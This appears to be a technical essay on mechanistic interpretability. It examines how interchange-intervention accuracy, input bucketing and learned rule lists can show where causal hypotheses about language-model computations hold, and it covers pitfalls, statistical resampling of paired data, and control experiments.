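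DAS searched for locations that work, so the match doesn't show that the ones it found are ineffective. But coverage of 50% or 75% isn't evidence that they matter. The 88% is better evidence, since an ineffective location could reach at most 75% with that pair of hypotheses. This is much less of a problem for addition, where an ineffective location would pass perfectly only on prompts that share the same value of the swapped quantity, and those are at most 10% of the prompts for any one hypothesis. Leaving out the swaps with no predicted change, as suggested earlier for comparing regions, would remove the ambiguity.

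Restricting a hypothesis to some inputs can also remove the swaps that would show it is wrong. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which causes the output. Swaps between the permitted inputs can't show which input is the cause. For the same reason, the hypotheses X+Y and Y+Z are indistinguishable on the 100 addition prompts where X equals Z. One reply to the post is that the hypothesis should include the restriction as an explicit condition, which is easier if a rule defines the region.

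### What a set can contain

A set of inputs can meet a minimum average IIA and still contain badly explained inputs, just as it can with a minimum average precision. Suppose every swap succeeds among 500 inputs. With a minimum of 0.8, the set can also include 58 inputs on which every swap fails, because 124,750 of the 155,403 pairs still pass. Even with a minimum of 0.95, it can include 12 of them. Requiring the set to be a clique would exclude them all, but it would also exclude an input that fails one swap in a thousand. A compromise would be to set a minimum for each input's own average IIA within the set.

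The IIA of a combined model also counts only swaps between inputs in the same set. If two hypotheses have 500 inputs each, this leaves out half of all pairs. The combined model makes no usable prediction for these pairs, because the variable that the swap should import is empty on the other prompt. The swaps could still be informative. If X+Y from a prompt in one set worked perfectly in a prompt from the other, the border between the sets would be in doubt.

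The algorithm selects and scores its sets on the same graph, so the reported IIA may be too high. But luck is unlikely to produce a large perfect set. If 70% of swaps succeeded at random across the 1,000 addition prompts, the largest clique would have only about 15 members. A perfect set of several hundred would be strong evidence that the failures are concentrated on particular inputs.

The alignments are a more likely source of overfitting. DAS trained on 256,000 pairs for addition and 4,096 for logic, and 4,096 is also the number of ordered pairs that 64 prompts can form. Each prompt would have appeared many times in training, so the graphs can't show whether an alignment would work on unseen prompts.

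Finally, the algorithm lists the prompts in each set but doesn't look for a condition that describes them. In the illustration of a combined model, that condition was the size of X. Training a classifier on the sets, as Li and colleagues do with theirs, supplies the missing step.

### When any algorithm fits any network

All of this depends on the map that DAS learns between a network's internal values and a hypothesis's variables. DAS allows only rotations. Nothing in the definition of the test requires that, and a more flexible map can find quantities that the network stores in a curved or tangled form. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network perfectly. The proof makes five assumptions:

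- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different internal values at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the internal values produces each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example suggests why this is possible. The internal values for 4+2+8 differ from those for any other prompt, so a flexible map can identify the prompt from them and relabel them as two parts, "X+Y is 6" and "everything else about 4+2+8". A swap then replaces the 6 with 12. No ordinary prompt produces the combination of 12 with "everything else about 4+2+8", so the map can translate it into any internal values that make the network answer 20. In that case the addition happens in the map, and the network may have reached its own answers in a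 completely different way.

Flexible maps can also be learned in practice. In the experiments, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm's one variable is the order of the names. With a neural network as the map, IIA reached 100% on models whose weights were still random. In a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map had almost perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

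Restricting the map to rotations removes the freedom that the proof relies on. In the same model, the IIA with a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's ability and approached 100% only at the end of training. The restriction also affected conclusions about location. In a small network that compared two pairs of items, rotations worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while flexible maps worked at every layer.

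The restriction to rotations is justified only if networks store the relevant quantities along straight directions (the linear representation hypothesis). Sutter, Minder and colleagues cite growing evidence against this hypothesis as a general rule. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model in which a non-linear representation carries a causal variable. For now, rotations are a reasonable default for language models, though a hypothesis that fails under a rotation may still be right.

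Testing on new inputs is a check that doesn't depend on this assumption. The flexible map's IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, because the map had learned to handle particular names rather than the order in which names appear. The proof shows only that a perfect map exists for the inputs in question, not that a map learned from some of them will work on the others.

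Limiting the map reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the deliberately absurd hypothesis that, in the language model Pythia-1b, the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Their map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates. Swaps had the predicted effect, and the model followed "the woman" with "are". The model has one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that pushes the verb towards the plural. The map had combined these directions into a single coordinate, although the model does not connect them.

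A plausible hypothesis can pass in the same way. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If the model does the same, importing "no carry" from 18+11 should change its answer from 91 to 81. A map of the same kind produced such changes in Llama 3.1 8B with high accuracy. Yet deleting the two coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model evidently hardly relies on them, unless other parts of the network made up for the loss. Rotations alone could not produce the carry result, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also create false features under stricter conditions.

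Researchers could apply the deletion test to each set in a partition. If a set belongs to the hypothesis X+Y, deleting the coordinates that supposedly hold X+Y should make the model answer prompts in that set incorrectly. If the model still answers correctly, the successful swaps may reflect a connection that the alignment created.

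## Can a region found by intervention be described by a rule?

A classifier trained on sets of inputs, like the one Li and colleagues use, can assign new inputs to those sets. But the features that best predict membership may be impossible to interpret, which makes it harder to turn the classifier into a rule.

### Buckets of interchangeable inputs

Li and colleagues test one hypothesis at one location in the model. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, as in the 2020 clique search, and call the result an interchangeability graph. A region, or "bucket", is a set of inputs with links between at least 98% of its pairs. A single failed swap therefore no longer keeps an input out, but the requirement is still strict, since a bucket of 200 inputs that all link to one another can add only two inputs with no links.

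Finding the largest bucket is NP-hard, so the search is greedy:

1. Start from one of the ten inputs with the most links.
2. Add the input that keeps the share of linked pairs highest. Continue until every possible addition would take the share below 98%.
3. Do the same from the other nine starting points, and keep the largest set.
4. Remove that set from the graph, and look for the next bucket in what remains. The last bucket takes all the leftovers.

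The classifier then learns to predict an input's bucket. It can use properties that a person has labelled, such as which item a question asks about, or features of the model's internal state.

### A logic task with a known answer

In the first task, a fine-tuned GPT-2 small reads six tokens and answers "true" or "false". The correct answer is (o1 and o2) or o3, where

- o1 means that the third and fifth tokens differ,
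- o2 means that the first and sixth tokens differ, and
- o3 means that the second and fourth tokens match.

The formula "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)" always gives the same answer, so the model's 99.7% accuracy doesn't show which formula the model follows.

Li and colleagues deliberately start with a crude hypothesis, that a certain location in the network holds the final answer. If it does, replacing the activation there with the one from another prompt should make the network give the other prompt's answer. This works for about 78% of swaps at one location well before the end of the network's computation.

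A simple explanation is that the location holds only o3. Each of the three quantities is true half the time, so "o1 and o2" is true for a quarter of prompts. Under this explanation, the crude hypothesis should perform as follows.

| "o1 and o2" in the two prompts | Share of swaps | Predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| False in both | 56% | 100% |
| True in both | 6% | 100% |
| True in one, false in the other | 38% | 50% |
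| All | 100% | 81% |

The total is close to the measured 78%. When "o1 and o2" is false in both prompts, the final answer is o3, so importing o3 has the same effect as importing the answer. The same condition separates the buckets, since "o1 and o2" is false in the main bucket and true in the other.

The main bucket provides real evidence because its answers vary and half of the swaps have to change them. In the other bucket, the answer is always "true", so the hypothesis predicts no change, and even a location with no effect would pass the test.

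The condition that separates the buckets suggests what the hypothesis left out. Li and colleagues add "o1 and o2" as a new intermediate quantity, search for it, and find a location that holds it almost perfectly. The rival formula never computes this quantity, so the result favours the first formula. They then repeat the procedure at an earlier location that fits "o1 and o2" only partly. There, o1 is false throughout the main bucket, which suggests that o1 is the next missing quantity.

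The second round of bucketing is weaker evidence than the first. If o1 is false, "o1 and o2" is false too, so no swap within that bucket should change anything. A direct search for each quantity gives better support, and it found o1 at that same earlier location.

The procedure also used knowledge of the formula to describe the buckets. One classifier received the truth values of o1, o2 and o3, which a researcher who didn't know the formula wouldn't have. That researcher could instead give a rule learner all 15 tests of whether two of the six tokens match. With negations, these tests form only 420 possible pairs of conditions, so the right pair would be easy to find. In a harder task, researchers might not think of the right tests.

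### Looking things up in a list

In the second task, which is about filling containers with liquids, the hypothesis is that the model looks up an answer by its group's position in the list. This hypothesis comes from earlier research on how language models retrieve facts from a prompt. If the question in one prompt is about the second group, copying the model's state at the end of that prompt into a run on another prompt should produce the answer from the second group in that other prompt.

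Li and colleagues ran the swaps in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct on 512 prompts, each with ten groups. Only 24% of pairs were linked. Most questions in the main bucket were about groups near the start or end of the list. They then trained two classifiers to identify the region for unseen prompts.

| How the classifier describes the region | IIA | Density |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about group 1, 2, 3 or 10 | 90% | 81% |
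| Features of the model's internal state | 98% | 97% |

(Li and colleagues number the groups from 0, so their version of the rule is {0, 1, 2, 9}.)

Both figures describe swaps between prompts that the classifier places in the region. IIA counts each swap separately, while density is the share of pairs for which the swap succeeds in both directions. Neither figure measures the region's coverage or the classifier's accuracy. If the questions are spread evenly over the ten groups, the position rule covers 40% of prompts. The paper doesn't give the other region's coverage, so that region's higher scores may partly reflect a smaller size. Dropping group 3 from the position rule might also raise its IIA.

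*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that a swap's success depends heavily on which group the source prompt asks about, and little on which group the receiving prompt asks about. If success depended only on the source prompt, a swap would work in both directions only when both prompts were good sources, so density would be the square of IIA. The two figures for the position rule fit this pattern, since the square of 90% is 81%.

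By the same reasoning, the overall density of 24% corresponds to an IIA of about 49%. Four of the ten groups have an IIA of 90% and together contribute 36 percentage points. The six middle groups contribute the other 13, which implies that about 22% of swaps from each of them succeed. This is close to the finding by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that position explained about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of lists of 20 groups.

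### Three mechanisms on the same prompt

Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found the failure in the middle by hand, by plotting results for each position. They also found two mechanisms that help to make up for it. Their example uses two prompts. The first states that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is about Ann. Copying the final state from the second prompt into the first could have three results:

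- If the state holds a position, the model answers "jam", from the second group.
- If it holds the name in the question, the model looks up Ann and answers "ale". This is the lexical mechanism.
- If it holds a pointer to the answer itself, the model finds "pie" in the first prompt and gives that. This is the reflexive mechanism.

A pointer to an answer differs from the answer itself. When the second prompt's answer was "cod", a word absent from the first prompt, the model did not output "cod". One layer later it did, because it had retrieved the word by then.

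The position signal is sharp at both ends of the list and blurred in the middle, where it often leads to a neighbouring group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built a model that scores each group by adding three contributions. Position contributes a bell curve whose width varies along the list, and the other two mechanisms each contribute a spike at one group. The next table compares its predictions with the behaviour of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct after swaps, on a task about musicians with 20 groups of three items. A score of 1 means identical probabilities.

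| Mechanisms included | Answer comes first in its group | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| No position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, without blur | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full model is clearly better than position alone, which does worse than treating all groups as equally likely. However, each comparison uses probabilities averaged over 150 swaps, so the scores don't measure how well the model predicts any single swap.

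Bucketing showed where the positional hypothesis works without anyone inspecting each position, but it didn't reveal the other two mechanisms. To find those, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had to design pairs of prompts on which the three hypotheses predict different answers. Li and colleagues' second bucket holds only the prompts that the first hypothesis failed to explain.

The position rule also applies only to prompts like those that produced it. Every prompt had ten groups, so the rule could not include a condition on list length. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, results for the middle of the list got worse as they added groups. When they inserted 10,000 tokens of filler text, the position signal almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group. With that filler, the rule would probably be wrong about groups 2 and 3.

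The format of the prompt may also matter. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied prompts in which someone removes an object from a box. In Gemma models, the removal also affected answers about other boxes, in a way that depended on position. This effect mostly disappeared when the prompt began with two worked examples. Richer text may need a different hypothesis. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) argues that accounts like the mixed mechanisms treat binding as one-dimensional, and proposes a grid with a cell for each combination of entity and relation.

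### Buckets in which the answer never changes

The third task asks Llama-3.1-8B which language people speak in a given city. It comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether a method can separate one attribute of an entity from the others. Swapping the language feature between Paris and Tokyo should make the model answer that people in Paris speak Japanese, but the model should still place Paris in Europe. *RAVEL* scores these two requirements separately, as "Cause" and "Iso". A location with no effect gets a perfect Iso score, so only Cause can show that the feature matters.

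Li and colleagues looked for the language feature with MDAS, a version of DAS that trains on both requirements together. Its IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were linked. Bucketing then produced one bucket of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Everything else went into a third bucket with a very low IIA.

The 98% figure is weak evidence that the hypothesis works for English or Spanish, because when both cities are English-speaking, the answer stays "English" whether the hypothesis is true or the swap does nothing. A location with no effect would link every pair of cities that share a language and no others, so the search would find the same buckets. If 28% of the cities were English-speaking and 14% Spanish-speaking, pairs within those two groups alone would give a density of about 10%.

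A location with no effect would also have an IIA equal to its density, and 14.3% is somewhat higher than 10%. Some swaps between languages may therefore have worked in one direction, unless the two figures come from different pairs. But if the feature carried language in general, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities would have linked to each other and been in the same bucket. Li and colleagues are right that the feature fails between languages, but the swaps can't support their description of it as highly faithful within English and Spanish.

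The 2020 clique search would have excluded the English bucket, because Geiger and colleagues first removed inputs with too few successful links in which the answer changed, and the English bucket has no such links. Requiring a readable rule would not exclude it. "The city is English-speaking" is short and clear, and describes the bucket almost perfectly, even though the test is too easy there.

When features are learned, the links themselves are open to further doubt. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared swapping a learned direction with swapping the model's whole state, using the same city-to-language task in Llama-3.2-3B. They trained DAS just before the output with cross-entropy, a standard objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect. On all 100 test pairs, swapping the learned direction moved the answer further than replacing the entire input did. This can happen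 because the rest of the state counteracts the direction's effect. Training DAS to match the network's own effect removed most of the excess.

Li and colleagues trained their features for the logic and language tasks with cross-entropy, so some links in those tasks may come more from the training objective than from the network. Copying the whole state at the same location would be a useful comparison. They already do this in their list task, so its links don't have the same problem.

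### Readable conditions and internal features

The internal features in these classifiers come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any input. Many, but not all, of these features correspond to something a person can name.

Internal features may have predicted the buckets better in the list task because they contain information that the group's number leaves out. Two prompts can both ask about group 3 while the model represents the position clearly in one and vaguely in the other. The SAE takes as input the same state that the swap copies, so it could detect this difference. A condition on the text could detect it only if someone worked out what makes the representation vague.

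A condition such as "feature 812 is above 3" (an invented example) still defines a region, and a researcher can check it on any prompt by running the model. But they can't easily write a prompt that satisfies it, or change the feature's value while keeping everything else the same. With the position rule, they can move a group from third to fifth place and rerun the swap, which makes it much easier to test whether the condition matters or only accompanies the real cause.

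In the language task, an SAE classifier predicted the buckets with 90% accuracy, but its most heavily weighted features gave "only weak signals" of the languages. The pattern was obvious from the cities in each bucket. People can therefore sometimes find a readable condition by looking at a bucket's members, even when the features that predict membership are hard to interpret.

A language model could help with this. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes an existing three-step method. An SAE converts texts into features, a statistical model selects the features that best predict some outcome, and a language model describes how texts that strongly activate each feature differ from texts that don't activate it. If the outcome were bucket membership, the descriptions would be candidate conditions for a rule. A researcher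 would then have to measure IIA again using the written condition instead of the feature, because the two may cover different prompts.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) describes SAE features in GPT-2 small with rules such as "a Canadian city appears, and later the word 'speaks'". One feature needed little more than "'If' appears, and later 'then'", but most needed around 100 such rules for a good description, and features in later layers were harder to describe. Over a quarter of features, even in the first layer, also had a rule under which some other word suppresses them. Examples that activate a feature don't reveal these exceptions, so a description based only on such examples can easily be incomplete. Translating a classifier with several SAE features into readable conditions could therefore produce hundreds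 of rules.

### What a decision list would change

The position rule in the list task is already a decision list with one rule and a default. A longer list would be useful for stating exceptions and naming other hypotheses. For example, in the logic task, "if o1 and o2, unexplained; else the crude hypothesis" describes the main bucket with a single exception. Unordered rules would need two overlapping entries, "o1 is false" and "o2 is false".

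Gur-Arieh and colleagues' findings suggest a list with more than one hypothesis:

1. If the question is about one of the first three groups or the last, the model uses position.
2. Else if the answer comes last in its group, it uses the lexical mechanism.
3. Else if the answer comes first in its group, it uses the reflexive mechanism.
4. Else unexplained.

This list makes a definite prediction about most of the middle groups, unlike a classifier that only separates good prompts from bad ones. Each rule could have its own coverage and IIA, so a reader would know which rules to distrust. Anyone could write new prompts to test the rules.

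The rule list would lose the blending, though, because it assigns one mechanism to each prompt, while Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that all three contribute to the same answer. When the answer comes last in its group, a model with only the lexical mechanism scored 0.48, about the same as a model that treats all groups as equally likely. That average includes groups at the ends of the prompt's list, where position dominates, so the second rule should do better within its own region. But the position signal fades gradually from the ends towards the middle, so any cutoff between group 3 and group 4 is partly arbitrary.

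A list could also use SAE features as conditions, which might recover some of the lost accuracy. It would look as simple as the list above, but readers would still need to find out what each feature responds to.

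## How would one fit and test a rule list over mechanistic hypotheses?

The list of position, lexical and reflexive rules came from reading Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results, but a researcher could instead learn such a list from intervention data. The procedure below does this for the invented arithmetic example. It combines the methods described so far and is not a published result.

No published study appears to have fitted an ordered rule list to the results of interchange interventions, but some come close. Sovrano and colleagues learn rules for when ablating a neuron changes whether an answer is right. An ablation involves only one prompt, so each prompt has one result per neuron, which an ordinary rule learner can use. Li and colleagues use interchange interventions, but their classifier only separates the prompts that one hypothesis explains from the rest.

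*WASD* (2026) builds rules from neuron activations. It holds a few neurons at the values they had on one prompt, and accepts the rule if the output stays the same on a large enough share of similar prompts. This applies the idea behind Anchors to a model's internals, so each rule describes an internal state that is enough to produce one output, not a region of inputs.

The closest parallel in statistics is Chiu's method, which starts from estimates of how much each person benefits from a treatment and summarises them with rules. The core of the procedure here is the same, except that the estimates are of how often a given hypothesis predicts the swap.

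### The steps

Suppose the researcher has 3,000 prompts that the model answers correctly, and divides them at random into three samples of 1,000.

1. On the first sample, choose the hypotheses and learn an alignment for each, meaning the location where its intermediate quantity supposedly sits.
2. On the second sample, score every prompt under every hypothesis.
3. Before looking at those scores, write down the conditions that rules may use.
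4. Learn a short list from the second sample. Each rule names one hypothesis and must cover at least 5% of the prompts. The default is "unexplained".
5. Freeze the list and the alignments, and write down which results would count as success.
6. Test the frozen list on the third sample, using new partner prompts.

The alignments need their own sample because finding them is already a large search. Pîslar and colleagues trained over 300 alignments for the addition task, across 12 layers and several subspace sizes. If the researcher scored prompts used to train an alignment, some regions could look well explained only because the alignment had fitted those prompts.

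The minimum coverage should leave enough prompts to test each rule. Sovrano and colleagues count a rule as good only if it covers at least 0.5% of the eligible prompts, while Li and colleagues' search accepts buckets of two. In a test sample of 1,000 prompts, a rule with 0.5% coverage would apply to about five, and one with 5% coverage would apply to about 50.

Suppose the second sample gives the same success rates as the invented table. In step 4, each prompt's loss is its failure rate under the hypothesis assigned to it, or 0.2 if it stays unexplained. The rule list's total loss is the average over all prompts plus a penalty of 0.01 per rule, as in CORELS.

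| List | Failures | Unexplained prompts | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unexplained | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| If A, H1; else unexplained | 0.035 | 0.120 | 0.01 | 0.165 |
| If A, H1; else if B, H2; else unexplained | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.02 | 0.160 |

No list built from A (both operands are below 50) and B (an operand ends in 5) has a total loss below 0.160. The second rule is only just worth including, because the best list would leave out H2 if the penalty per rule were above 0.015. A researcher should therefore set the penalties before seeing the scores, and report the shorter list as a close alternative.

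### Which pairs should count?

The main technical obstacle is in step 2. Rule learners such as CN2 and CORELS need one score per input, but every interchange intervention involves two inputs. It takes internal values from the model's run on a source prompt and inserts them into the run on a receiving prompt. A region's score therefore depends on which pairs the researcher counts.

Suppose H1 predicts 95% of swaps correctly when both prompts are in A, and 15% of all other swaps. If the sources come from all 1,000 prompts, 40% of them are in A, so a receiving prompt in A scores 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 15%, or 47%. If the sources come only from A, the same prompt scores 95%. A would therefore count as either unexplained or an excellent region, depending only on where the sources come from.

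One remedy is to score every prompt against a fixed pool of sources. The researcher picks, say, 50 source prompts at random, swaps from each into every prompt in the second sample, and records for each prompt the share of results that the hypothesis predicts. Each prompt then has a single score, so any rule learner will work. Scores are comparable across regions because every prompt is tested against the same sources. Testing two hypotheses takes 100,000 swaps, compared with about two million for all ordered pairs.

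The researcher needs to score each prompt both as a receiver, by swapping from the pool into it, and as a source, by swapping from it into the pool. In Li and colleagues' list task, success seemed to depend almost entirely on the source prompt. If the researcher scored prompts only as receivers, every prompt would average about 49%, and no rule could separate the good ones from the bad. Scoring them as sources too would reveal the region but take twice the computation.

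A small pool of sources also adds an error that more receiving prompts can't reduce. If success rates vary between sources with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average over 50 sources has a standard error of about three points. This is one reason to draw a new pool for the final test.

The other remedy is to rescore pairs inside each region. For each candidate rule, the researcher averages the results of only the swaps between prompts that the rule covers. After adding a rule to the list, the researcher removes the prompts it covers and scores the next candidates on pairs of the remaining prompts. Pîslar and colleagues do this with sets of inputs, and in the example above it would give A a score of 95%. The method requires results for all the pairs, or a large sample of them, but the researcher can store these and look them up for each candidate.

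When comparing whole lists, the researcher should average over the pairs within each region, then weight each region by its number of prompts. A region of 400 prompts has 79,800 pairs and a region of 150 has 11,175, so weighting by pairs would make the first count about seven times as much as the second, although it has less than three times as many prompts.

A more serious weakness of rescoring within regions is that the test can become easier as the region narrows. Li and colleagues' bucket of English-speaking cities scored about 98% because swapping one English-speaking city for another should never change the answer. A fixed pool would have exposed this. If 28% of the pool's cities were English-speaking and the swaps did nothing, English-speaking cities would score only 28%. Within-region scoring needs a safeguard, such as counting only the swaps for which the hypothesis predicts a changed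 answer.

A fixed pool can be too strict, missing a hypothesis that works only when both prompts are in its region, while within-region scoring can be too lenient, giving a high score to a hypothesis that has hardly been tested. A sensible compromise is to learn the list with a fixed pool and then, in the final test, break down each region's score by the source prompt's region. Neither remedy helps if success depends on a relation between the two prompts, such as having the same wording, because no condition on a single prompt can express that relation. The result would be a rule about pairs of prompts rather than a region of inputs.

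### Why 499,500 pairs are not 499,500 observations

A sample of 1,000 prompts contains 1,000 × 999 / 2, or 499,500, pairs. Each prompt appears in 999 of them, so one prompt with an unusual internal state can spoil hundreds of swaps. A standard error calculated as if the pairs were independent would therefore be too small.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, describe data of this kind with a simple model. Applied to swaps, it says that

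result for prompts i and j = overall average + effect of i + effect of j + noise specific to the pair.

If the prompts' effects have variance s² and the pair noise has variance v², the average over all pairs of N prompts has a variance of

4s²/N + 2v²/(N(N−1)).

The second term shrinks with the number of pairs, but the first shrinks only with the number of prompts. Suppose a hypothesis predicts about 76% of swaps correctly, and the standard deviations are 0.1 for the prompts' effects and 0.4 for the pair noise. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.64 percentage points, whereas treating the pairs as independent would give 0.06. The 499,500 pairs therefore give only about as much precision as 4,500 independent ones. In a region of 150 prompts, the standard error is 1.7 points, and assuming independence would give 0.4.

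Collecting more prompts doesn't fix the naive calculation. Gueyap Kounga (2023), in *Nonseparable Dyadic Regression*, simulated pairwise data in which the errors of two pairs that share a member had a correlation of one third. The naive 95% intervals contained the true value only 42% of the time with 50 units. With 200 units, this fell to 29% because the intervals shrank much faster than the real uncertainty.

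The solution is to resample prompts instead of pairs:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the test sample at random, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Rebuild all the pairs among the drawn prompts from the stored results. A prompt drawn twice brings its pairs twice. Drop any pair that consists of a prompt and its own copy.
3. Recalculate every hypothesis's score in every region, keeping the rule list fixed.
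4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each score form its confidence interval.

Tieman and Markou used this method on 703 pairs formed from 38 language models. In Gueyap Kounga's simulations, resampling units raised the intervals' coverage to 90–94%, just below the intended 95%. When the units had no shared effect, the intervals were too wide and contained the true value at least 98.5% of the time. The survey *Network Data* (2019) describes a more elaborate procedure by Menzel that adapts to that case.

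*Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) compares several resampling schemes for data on pairs of images. With large samples, two reproduce the mean and variance of the estimated error rate, and two others do not. One of the successful schemes resamples images much as above, but replaces each self-pair with a randomly chosen real pair instead of dropping it.

With a fixed pool, the researcher should resample its members and the scored prompts separately, since both are samples. Resampling only the prompts would leave out the three-point error from the choice of sources.

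### Reading the final table

Suppose the third sample gives the following scores, averaged over a new pool of sources drawn from all kinds of prompts. They match the second sample's scores exactly to keep the example simple, though real scores would usually drop a little.

| Region | Prompts | H1 score | H2 score | The list assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.91 | 0.20 | H1 |
| B without A | 150 | 0.40 | 0.90 | H2 |
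| Neither | 450 | 0.17 | 0.40 | Unexplained |

The two scores of about 0.9 show that each hypothesis works where the list assigns it, and the low scores beside them show that neither would work in the other's region. Using H1 for both of the first two regions would predict 77% of swaps correctly there, compared with 91% for the list.

If H1 also scored about 0.9 on "B without A", the split between those regions would be unnecessary, and the list should assign H1 to both, even if H2 scored 0.90 on the second. If H1 and H2 both scored about 0.9 in both regions, the tests would not distinguish the hypotheses, and the researcher would need swaps for which they predict different answers. If H1 instead scored about 0.5 in all three regions, it would fail about equally often in each, so the regions would not help explain its failures. The researcher should then look for better conditions or correct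 the hypothesis.

An average over sources can hide another reason to doubt the split. About 40% of the pool comes from A, so H1's score of 0.40 on "B without A" could mean that every swap from a source in A succeeds and every other swap fails. H1's quantity would then have its predicted effect in both regions whenever the source came from A, and the failures would come from the sources. Breaking the score down by the source's region would show whether this is happening. In A itself, even if every swap from a source in A succeeded, the other swaps would need to succeed about 85% of the time to produce the average of 0.91, so H1 doesn't depend on both prompts being in A.

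The success criteria from step 5 might require each assigned hypothesis to have a score with a lower confidence limit above 80%, and to outscore every other hypothesis in its region by at least 20 points. The researcher should calculate the difference in scores within each resample, because both scores come from the same prompts.

### Controls

A shuffled control checks whether the learner finds regions in noise. The simplest version leaves the swap results unchanged and shuffles the prompts' descriptions, so each prompt receives the conditions of another prompt chosen at random. This keeps the dependence between pairs and breaks only the link between conditions and scores. The researcher then repeats step 4 from the beginning.

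With the penalties used above, a rule covering 100 prompts is worth adding only if it has fewer than ten failures. On shuffled data, H1 would fail on about 50 of them, so the learner should return an empty list almost every time. With no penalty per rule and a minimum of five prompts, the learner could return a long list even on shuffled data, because some sets of five prompts would have no failures by chance. If it does, the penalties or the minimum coverage should be raised before the third sample is used.

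To test whether dividing the prompts helps regardless of where the borders are, the researcher also forms random regions of 400, 150 and 450 prompts and scores both hypotheses in each. H1 should score about 0.50 in every region and H2 about 0.40. With one result per prompt, H2 would rarely exceed 0.47 in a random region of 150 prompts, far below the 0.90 in the table.

Random sets are a weak baseline, however, because the prompts in them have nothing in common. A stronger baseline uses random rules from the same vocabulary with similar coverage, such as "the first operand is even". The regions these rules define are also describable, and may make some swaps easier in the same way that the learned regions do. It also helps to calculate what each region would score if the swaps had no effect, since a hypothesis should clearly exceed that score.

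The scoring method can change what a control appears to show. On held-out prompts, Sovrano and colleagues got a higher share of good rules from shuffled splits than from learned ones. When they selected and scored rules on all the prompts, the order reversed, and 90% of the rules from learned splits counted as good, compared with 72% from shuffled splits. At step 5, a researcher should therefore also decide how to score the controls.

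### When a list is the wrong form

A decision list works best when there are a few large regions and some exceptions. If each of the eight combinations of three conditions needs a different hypothesis, a list requires seven rules and a default. A reader who reaches the last rule has to remember that the first six did not apply. A decision tree reaches any region with three questions, and the path to each region describes it completely.

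Overlapping rules are better than an ordered list when two hypotheses hold on the same prompts. Suppose H1 and H2 were each right on 90% of the prompts that satisfy both A and B. The list would assign those prompts to H1 because its rule comes first, and a reader would not learn that H2 also works there. Separate rules, "if A, H1 works" and "if B, H2 works", would show both. This problem does not arise in the invented example, because H2 is right on only 20% of the prompts in the overlap.

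Any hard partition misleads when several mechanisms contribute to one answer. Pîslar and colleagues' combined model activates only one hypothesis per prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' model instead sums the contributions of all three mechanisms, with weights that depend on position, and its predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the language model's behaviour. The blurred position signal alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer came in its group.

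The three mechanisms also interact. When the lexical and positional signals point to nearby groups, the lexical contribution grows and the positional one shrinks. When the lexical and reflexive signals point to nearby groups, the reflexive signal suppresses the lexical one. The dominant mechanism can therefore depend on the pair of prompts in the swap, and a rule about a single prompt could not capture that. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' model omits these interactions, so a simple weighted sum can be a good approximation even when it is not exact.

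The 450 unexplained prompts in the invented example could be a case of this kind. H1 scores 0.17 there and H2 scores 0.40. A third, unknown mechanism might produce these scores, but so might a mixture of H1 and H2. If the hypotheses' quantities sit in separate coordinates, the researcher can swap both at once from the same source. If swapping either quantity alone usually leaves the answer unchanged, but swapping both produces the answer for the source's values, that would be evidence that each mechanism compensates when the other is changed on these prompts. The rule could then assign weights to H1 and H2 instead of choosing between them. If the joint swap also fails, "unexplained" remains the right label.
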